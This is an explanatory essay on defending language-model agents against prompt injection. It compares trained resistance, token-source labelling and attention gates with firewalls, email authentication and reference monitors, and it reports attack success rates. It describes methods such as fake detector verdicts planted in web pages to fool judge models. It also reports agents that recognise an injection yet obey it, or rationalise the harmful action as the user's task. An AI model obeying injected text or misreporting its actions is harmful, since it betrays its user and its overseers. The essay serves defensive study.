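The fix was decades old by then. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes a review by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Of these, 41.5% belong to types that have been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames organisational culture and slow adoption, not a missing technique. The article adds that the review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges by software makers achieved so little.

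Parameterised queries take less work than some of the other changes CISA wants, such as rewriting old programs in a safer language. But a programmer has to use them in every query that takes outside input, and an attacker needs only one query where the programmer forgot. Frameworks that parameterise queries by default probably helped more than advice did, because they protect even programmers who have never heard of SQL injection.

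### Checking the sender and the program

Email has no equivalent of the parameterised query, because a reader has to read the message to be of any use to the sender or to himself. What providers could fix was forgery. The original mail protocol lets a sender put any address in the "From" line, and three later standards let the receiving server check it:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the machine contacting it is on the list.
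- With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature to the message, and the receiving server verifies it with a key that the domain publishes. Altering the signed text breaks the signature.
- DMARC connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. At least one of them has to pass for the same domain as in the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes what receivers should do with failures, which can be to reject them, to treat them as spam or to do nothing.

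Without DMARC, a fraudster could pass SPF for his own domain while the "From" line showed a bank's. SPF, DKIM and DMARC do not check what a message means. DKIM's signature covers the text, but only to detect changes.

From February 2024, Google required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated mail to Gmail users. That figure measures compliance with the rules and is weak evidence about fraud, especially as the rules accept a DMARC policy that takes no action on failures. Spam still made up nearly half of the world's email in 2025.

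A spammer can also comply with sender authentication. He can register a domain that resembles a bank's, publish the right records, sign his mail and pass every check. If he takes over a real employee's account, his mail passes as the employee's. Authentication still makes reputation more useful, because complaints about signed mail can be tied to the domain that signed it.

Sender authentication also matters for an assistant if its developer gives some senders more authority than others. The SecPO paper by Chen and colleagues gives an email from someone the user knows as an example of clearly trusted input. DMARC can stop a stranger from forging a contact's address to get that treatment, provided the contact's domain tells receivers to reject messages that fail the check. It doesn't help if the stranger has the contact's password, or if the contact innocently forwards the stranger's text.

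For malware, the closest counterpart is an allow-list of approved programs. An administrator lists the programs that may run, by hash or by the publisher's digital signature, and the operating system refuses everything else. This blocks new malware even if no antivirus vendor has ever seen it. The administrator has to approve every update and every unusual tool, which is easier on a cash register than on a programmer's laptop. An attacker can still misuse an approved program. Log4Shell attacks, for example, exploited Java software that the operator had chosen to run, and approved programs that run scripts or macros will often run an attacker's too.

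### Marking every token

In a language model, the closest equivalent to a parameterised query is a label showing where each piece of text came from. Message types such as StruQ's data section provide one, but their markers show only where the text begins and ends. A model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a table, so the word "forward" has the same embedding in the owner's request as in a stranger's email.

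Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), a method from 2024, adds a learned list of numbers for the text's source to each token's embedding. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) also describes AIR, a 2025 method that adds a signal of this kind at every layer of the model. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. The operation takes the numbers in pairs, swaps each pair and changes one sign:

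(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters to learn. The application supplies a second list alongside the tokens, with 0 for each instruction token and 1 for each data token, and the program that runs the model rotates the tokens marked 1. If an email client always marks emails as data, an attacker can't prevent the rotation, because he controls only the characters in his email, and they can't change the list. This part of the defence holds for every input, as the gap in the SQL query does.

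The model then has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues trained their model on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with data, none containing an attack. When they gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead of data, with everything else unchanged, the model obeyed it almost twice as often.

ASIDE lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one collection of texts and from 45.6% to 28.1% on the kind of attack StruQ was built to resist. ISE made almost no difference on average, although *Semantic Overlays* notes that it did better than ASIDE against direct injections on one model, Qwen3.

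The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that a model can distinguish instructions from data and still obey injected instructions. A simple classifier reading the ASIDE model's internal state could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer, whereas an ordinary model needed several layers to separate them. Yet StruQ-style attacks still succeeded 41.3% of the time against the ASIDE model, compared with 43.3% against the ordinary model. Training against attacks might have taught the ASIDE model to make better use of the label, but that would again be learned resistance.

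### Adaptive attacks on marked text

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, use the label at a later stage. At each token, a model gathers information from earlier tokens and gives each of them a weight. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The researchers give each head a learned factor g between 0 and 1 for each source of text, and recalculate the weights w:

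new weight of token j = g(source of j) · wⱼ / Σ g(source of i) · wᵢ

If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an email, and its factors are 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email, the email's share falls from 50% to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Other heads can keep attending to the email, so the model can still summarise it. This method learns 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B, while Meta-SecAlign's trains 349 million.

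The team trained both defences on the same data and attacked them with RL-Hammer, which learns to write injections. The table gives the highest attack success rate that any RL-Hammer attacker achieved.

| Model and attack | No added defence | Meta-SecAlign's training | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, RL-Hammer | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attack | 16% | 5% | 0% |
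| Llama-3.3-70B, RL-Hammer | 99% | 82% | 1% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy, but it still failed 97% of the time without the gates. With the gates, it did better than the commercial GPT-5.6 Luna, which RL-Hammer attacked successfully in 36% of cases.

The 10% and 1% probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning doesn't improve unless some attempts succeed, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its practice attempts. An attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign's version did better against the gated model than the one trained against the gated model itself. Shilov and colleagues didn't report a test with human attackers or with the 800-attempt search that broke Meta-SecAlign.

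They did test an attacker who has a copy of the model and calculates which meaningless tokens to append to the injection. After 50 rounds of automated improvement aimed at the gates, this attack succeeded on half of the examples, but it still needed roughly three times as much computing power to do so as it did against the other versions of GPT-OSS-20B. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), which also builds the source of each token into the model, reports that its design cut the success of two such attacks by more than a factor of ten. Those attacks looked for one text that would work across many examples, which is harder for the attacker than fitting a new text to each one.

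When Shilov's team adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model lost the ability to call tools, completing about 10% of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other tests. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so a careless adaptation is unlikely. Zverev and colleagues had tested ASIDE only on single-turn tasks and left longer conversations for later. A low attack success rate would mean nothing for a model that can't call tools, so we can't learn much from these results about how ASIDE would hold up against adaptive attacks in an agent.

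Meta-SecAlign's training also cut Llama's accuracy on maths problems from 93.7% to 2.0% when the problem came after one worked example and all of the text was marked as trusted. The accuracy fell because the model often answered an example instead of the final question. Besides learning about trust, it had apparently learned from the layout of its training data to follow the first instruction. The gated model scored 93.2%. The researchers think that more varied training data might have prevented the problem.

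### How far the separation goes

There is a fairly good case that these methods bring models closer to a real separation between instructions and data. David C's objection that a model has no built-in separation applies better to markers in the text than to ASIDE, which gives the model different numbers for the two kinds of text. With the gates, GPT-OSS-20B also recognised tool outputs more reliably and identified injected text less strongly as the user's.

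Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model of the usual design can guarantee the separation. Their first step concerns somebody who has to guess from the model's internal numbers whether a token came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally common, the best possible guesser is wrong at a rate of

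error = ½ · (1 − TV)

where TV runs from 0, if the two sources produce the same numbers equally often, to 1, if they never produce the same ones. A word with the same embedding in both places keeps TV below 1. Rotating the embeddings removes this problem at the input, as the perfect classifier on Llama confirms.

The rest of the argument still applies to ASIDE. The email's tokens enter the same calculation that decides whether to call a tool, and no finite training set covers every way of writing an email. The argument also applies to the gates, because a learned factor can come close to 0 but never reach it. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that prevent text like the email from influencing the decision, and designs in which a program outside the model makes decisions about tools.

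Their theorem is weaker than it sounds, though. It requires the model to choose its actions with exactly the same probabilities whatever encoding the content uses, so a model that asked for the user's permission slightly more often when an email was in code would fail the requirement. That failure doesn't mean an attacker can make the model forward the inbox.

Even so, the evidence for now better supports the view that resistance is still probabilistic. In a database, programmers wrote the code that handles the value in a query's placeholder, and that code can only store or compare the value. In ASIDE and the gated models, the application labels text with the same certainty, but how the model then treats that text depends on learned weights.

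Like parameterised queries, the label also depends on the application's developer. A developer who pastes a customer's email into the user's message puts command and data back into one string, and the model will treat all of it as coming from the user.

Strict separation is also the wrong rule for some tasks, such as installing a program by following the instructions on its web page. On AgentDyn, where an agent often has to act on what it reads, Llama-3.3-70B completed 33.7% of the tasks without the gates and 18.3% with them. The gates also reduced the share of injected instructions that GPT-OSS-20B reported, from 11.0% to 3.1%, when it was asked to summarise emails and report any such instructions.

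## When one language model is both the defence and the target

A stranger's email, unlike the value in a parameterised query, enters the calculation that decides what the program does, even when attention gates reduce its influence. Security engineers have had a standard for judging such designs since 1972.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might be hostile and able to run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

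- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus, and somebody has to verify them too.
- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can change the mechanism can switch off the protection.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635, met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so it wasn't always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as part of the mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

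Web application firewalls, antivirus engines and trained models don't meet the standard either, but they fall short in different places.

**Always invoked.** A firewall checks only the requests that pass through it, and an attacker who finds the application's own network address may be able to bypass it. Antivirus does nothing on a computer where it has expired or is switched off. A trained model does better here, because every email the assistant reads passes through the weights that hold its learned resistance. However, nothing in an ordinary model's design makes the outcome depend on where a text came from. The role probes showed that a model can process a stranger's text largely as if the user had written it.

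A web request normally can't edit the firewall's rules, although attackers have exploited flaws in firewall software itself. Antivirus is more exposed because it runs on the computer under attack, and some malware disables it. Reading an email doesn't change a model's weights, so in a narrow sense the model is hard to tamper with. But its response also depends on everything else in its input, including the attacker's text, so one sentence of an email can make the next one more persuasive. By contrast, a web request can raise its own score under the Core Rule Set, a set of firewall rules, but it can't change the threshold for blocking.

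**Small enough to verify.** An engineer can read every rule in a firewall, though the application may still interpret a request differently. An antivirus engine needs parsers for so many file formats that it can't be tested completely. Llama-3.3-70B has about 70 billion weights, more than 200,000 times the number of instructions that Anderson considered too many. The comparison is loose, since a weight isn't an instruction and the program that runs the model is fairly short. But the behaviour that needs checking comes from the weights, and nobody can work it out by reading them.

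Anderson also considered hiring people to attack the system as a substitute for verification. He thought these "tiger teams" could reveal flaws but never establish security. If a team found no way in, the system's security would remain unknown. Nasr's team reached much the same view of tests on language models 53 years later.

A short program that checks the recipient's address against a list comes much closer to a reference monitor than a language model does, if all outgoing mail has to pass through the program. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that such limits on an agent's actions hold regardless of the model's reasoning, but make the agent less flexible.

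Even a perfect reference monitor would not solve the whole problem, because Anderson's concept assumes that the system always knows who is using it. When an email tricks an assistant into forwarding the inbox, the assistant makes the request on the mailbox owner's behalf. The owner may forward her own mail, so a monitor that checks only her permissions will allow it. Developers therefore also need a defence that takes into account who instigated the action, and model-enforced privilege is an attempt to provide one.

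### One success for the attacker

An attack that gets past a web application firewall still fails if the application has no matching flaw, and a fraudulent email that passes a spam filter still has to convince its reader. Learned resistance has no such second stage, because the model that reads the injection also chooses the action. An injection that overcomes the model's resistance therefore already controls what the model does.

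Ordinary code also enforces a filter's verdict, blocking any request whose score crosses the threshold. A language model may write that a text looks suspicious and still obey it, because the suspicion is only one influence on what it does next. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) describes several such failures in Qwen-2.5-14B, an older open model. Sometimes the agent expressed uncertainty about an injected instruction, or objected outright, and still followed it. In other cases, which the paper calls rationalised and puts at 10.9%, it acknowledged the injection or presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. Newer models probably fail this way less often, but the example shows that recognising an attack and resisting it are different abilities.

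### The missing record

Firewalls and virus scanners usually log what they block, and textbook descriptions of the reference monitor include an audit trail that attackers can't alter. Learned resistance produces no such record. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks combined with 56 attack scenarios, in 41,824 attacked runs, and found that explicit refusals were rare. An operator who searches the models' answers for refusals will therefore miss most attempted attacks.

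When resistance fails, the hijacked model writes the account of what happened. Dziemian and colleagues' competition mostly required attacks to hide the harmful action. They point out that most agents also show a history of their tool calls. But these histories are too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

David C advises operators to log outside the model and to consider keeping its full input and output along with every tool call. An attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls could reveal one in preparation. These records provide much of what a firewall log does, but they don't include a verdict on each input, because a record of actions doesn't distinguish a model that resisted an injection from one that overlooked it.

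### The same model everywhere

Two companies that use the same version of a model are using identical weights, so an attacker can develop an injection on his own account and use it against both. Suppose that 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance that a particular injection will work. If the chances are independent, it works at ten of them on average. If it works either everywhere or nowhere, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that it works at none of them and a 1% chance that it works at all 1,000.

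One attack can work against many users of the older filters too. Every customer of the antivirus company Cylance had the same model, so adding strings from one game to malware could get it past the model on any of their computers. But a spam filter trained on one person's mail differs from everyone else's, and firewall operators can add their own rules.

Real assistants fall between the two cases in the example, because companies give the same model different prompts, tools and detectors. Injections that succeeded in the competition often worked again on the same model, and those that beat the strongest model usually worked on others too. But Dziemian's team published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen and on none of the closed models.

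### What the model has that a filter lacks

The comparison with filters also leaves out an advantage of the model. Unlike a detector that reads only the email, the model has the user's request, the earlier conversation and the application's label for the source of each text.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses this argument against "AI firewalling", which means putting a classifier between an agent and the outside world. Fully developed attacks increasingly resemble fraud, and detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The article's example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It claims that the assistant is authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when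 the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails.

Some of this disadvantage comes from how developers build detectors. The detectors that Cao and colleagues tested receive the user's instruction as well as the web page, and a developer could also supply the rest of the conversation. Doing so would make the detector slower and give the attacker more text to exploit.

Model size also matters. On web pages that Cao's team had kept out of its training data, GPT-5.4 caught 92.1% of the injections when used as a detector, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97.4%. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, which still has only 86 million weights, caught 9.4%. *INFUSE* also reports that classifiers built to moderate chats transfer poorly to injections hidden in an agent's surroundings. The detection rates measure how well models recognise injections when asked to look for them, so they don't show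 that the same models would resist injections while doing another task.

A trained model can also ignore an injection and finish the task, whereas a detector that discards the whole document also discards the information the user needed. Under one attack, PIPETTE's retrained agent completed 58.1% of its tasks, compared with 16.2% for an agent behind a detector, according to Help Net Security. But a good detector can avoid disrupting harmless work. Cao's team ran detectors alongside a browsing agent for 7,605 steps. WebAgentGuard-8b raised false alarms on 13.1% of them and made the agent fail 7.9% more often. Both figures were about 0.25% for the team's own detector, WARD-2b.

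### Two layers that each miss 5%

The model's advantages and weaknesses both suggest adding a separate detector, and many operators do. How much it adds depends on whether the two defences fail on the same attacks. Suppose that the detector misses 5% of attacks and the model obeys 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks succeed. If the attacks that the detector misses are exactly those that the model obeys, 5% succeed and one of the layers is useless. In general,

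P(both fail) = P(A) · P(B | A)

where P(A) is the share of attacks that get past the detector, and P(B | A) is the share of those that the model then obeys. If P(B | A) is 50%, then 2.5% of attacks succeed, ten times the figure for independent failures.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several defences at once. For a detector and the model it protects, the cause could be a shared base model or similar training data. It could also be the attack itself, since an injection written as an ordinary office instruction contains little for a detector to flag and gives the model a plausible reason to comply.

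The published success rate for a model on its own estimates P(B), not P(B | A). To measure P(B | A), a tester has to send the model only the attacks the detector missed. If the detector misses 5%, collecting 100 such attacks takes about 2,000 attempts.

Nasr's search attack is a harder test of two layers. It broke 96% of the tasks protected by Meta-SecAlign's training, 71% of those protected by the detector PIGuard, and 64% of those protected by both. The combined figure would have been 68% if the failures were independent and 71% if they overlapped completely. With 80 tasks, these figures differ by only a few successes, which is too close to show whether the failures were related. Either way, a layer that fails almost every time adds little protection.

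### Judges built from language models

A detector as large as the main model would catch more attacks but cost more to run. Red Hat doubts that even this would be safe, since an attacker who can trick the main model might also be able to trick the detector.

In October 2025 OpenAI released Guardrails, a set of checks for applications. Some are ordinary programs, such as a filter for web addresses. Others use a language model to judge whether a text is a jailbreak, or whether a tool's use or output departs from what the user wanted. McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, tested these judges with their default settings. The judges blocked a jailbreak and a web page containing an injection, with 95% confidence that each was malicious. The researchers then added text that misled the judges about how to score the attacks. The judges let both through, and the main model followed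 them.

McCauley and Schulz's examples clearly show that a judge can fall for an injection, but they give little indication of how often, because they come without success rates and cover only one small judge model, GPT-4.1 mini. Their company also sells competing security products. They conclude that a judge will be vulnerable whenever the main model is. Their own attack doesn't quite support that, because one part of the text targeted the main model and another the judge. Both models shared the general weakness of reading the attacker's words, but the examples don't show that one sentence fooled both. A judge from another company might have failed in the same way. Testing this would require running the same attacks against a judge built on the main model and a judge built on a different one, which McCauley and Schulz didn't do.

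Cao's team measured the weakness on a larger scale, with detectors for web pages. The team added fake verdicts to pages that already contained an injection, in the format the detector uses to report its findings. On one test set, the share of injections that WebAgentGuard-8b caught fell from 84.7% to 26.8% when the pages' HTML also contained a fake verdict. An early version of WARD-2b, trained only on ordinary injections, caught as few as 17.3% in one test.

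The team then trained WARD-2b on 10,500 pages with text aimed at the detector and an equal number of harmless pages. After this and a further round of training against an adaptive attacker, it caught every attack of this kind in all 15 tests. The test texts were not in the training data, but they were fixed in advance. In a separate test with adaptive attacks on tasks such as summarising documents, 3.1% of attacks succeeded against WARD-2b, compared with 92.1% against Prompt Guard. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that training can make a judge more resistant, just as it can for the main model. The judge also has the easier task, because it only has to return a verdict.

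Putting another detector in front of the judge is less promising. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers a study in which three methods of detecting injections against judges missed between 40% and 100% of them. It also describes a weakness that was worse in larger judges, which tended to solve the question themselves instead of assessing someone else's answer.

### Giving the judge something else to read

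Google took a different approach in Chrome, where a second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Both the critic and the agent are built with Gemini models, but the critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the unfiltered web content, so a page can't address it directly.

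The shared model matters less in this design because an injection that controls the agent doesn't automatically reach the critic. An attacker might still get some text to the critic, for example in the name of a product the agent is trying to buy. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but says its job is simpler. The critic is better at catching actions that don't serve the user's goal than at catching poor ways of serving it. For example, if a hotel's web page falsely claims its competitors are full, booking that hotel still matches the user's request.

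When the critic rejects an action, it gives the agent feedback for a new plan, and after repeated rejections the agent can return control to the user. Allowing retries slightly weakens the critic, because a hijacked agent could keep proposing variations. Chrome also uses ordinary code to restrict the web addresses that the model generates to known public ones, so the agent can't leak a secret in a made-up link. Google hasn't published error rates for the critic, so the argument for it rests on its design.

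OpenAI has a similar check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url. It checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before reaching this check, because the trained model refuses. The check applies to the remaining attacks, which are the cases that determine P(B | A).

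### A firewall or a deceived employee

Red Hat makes the best practical case for the comparison with firewalls. It compares the detectors around language models to web application firewalls, which help cover holes in applications that nobody can properly harden but are "at best a safety net". Firewall operators already expect some attacks to get through, and they don't treat the firewall as a substitute for fixing the application. Anderson similarly saw little chance of making a system secure afterwards if nobody had designed security into it from the start. Red Hat also argues that a system's designers should decide how much to trust each source of data, because the people who train the model don't know how others will use it.

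This argument is strong for detectors but applies only partly to the trained model, because a firewall gives programmers time to repair the application, and an operator has no equivalent repair for a language model. David C's warning against treating prompt injection like SQL injection also applies. People who think of prompt injection as a familiar flaw may wait for a fix that never comes, or buy a product advertised as stopping it. He advises them to distrust such claims, and not to use a language model at all if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

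OpenAI prefers to compare the model with a person. Its *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a form of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. In its article on agent design, the company describes a customer service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to succeed in lying to or threatening the employee, so other systems cap the refunds. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

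The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and companies can teach people to recognise them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models that the developer is responsible for fixing. The Decoder suspects that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

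The Decoder is right about who is responsible, but the comparison with an employee still leads to sensible designs, since a cap on refunds works whether the mistake is human or technical. An employee is a closer match for learned resistance than a firewall is, because an employee also knows the job, reads the whole message and acts on what it says. The comparison's weak point is that employees differ from one another. A fraudster who deceives one clerk learns something about clerks in general, but he can't practise on an exact copy of the next one, as an attacker with an account on the same assistant can.
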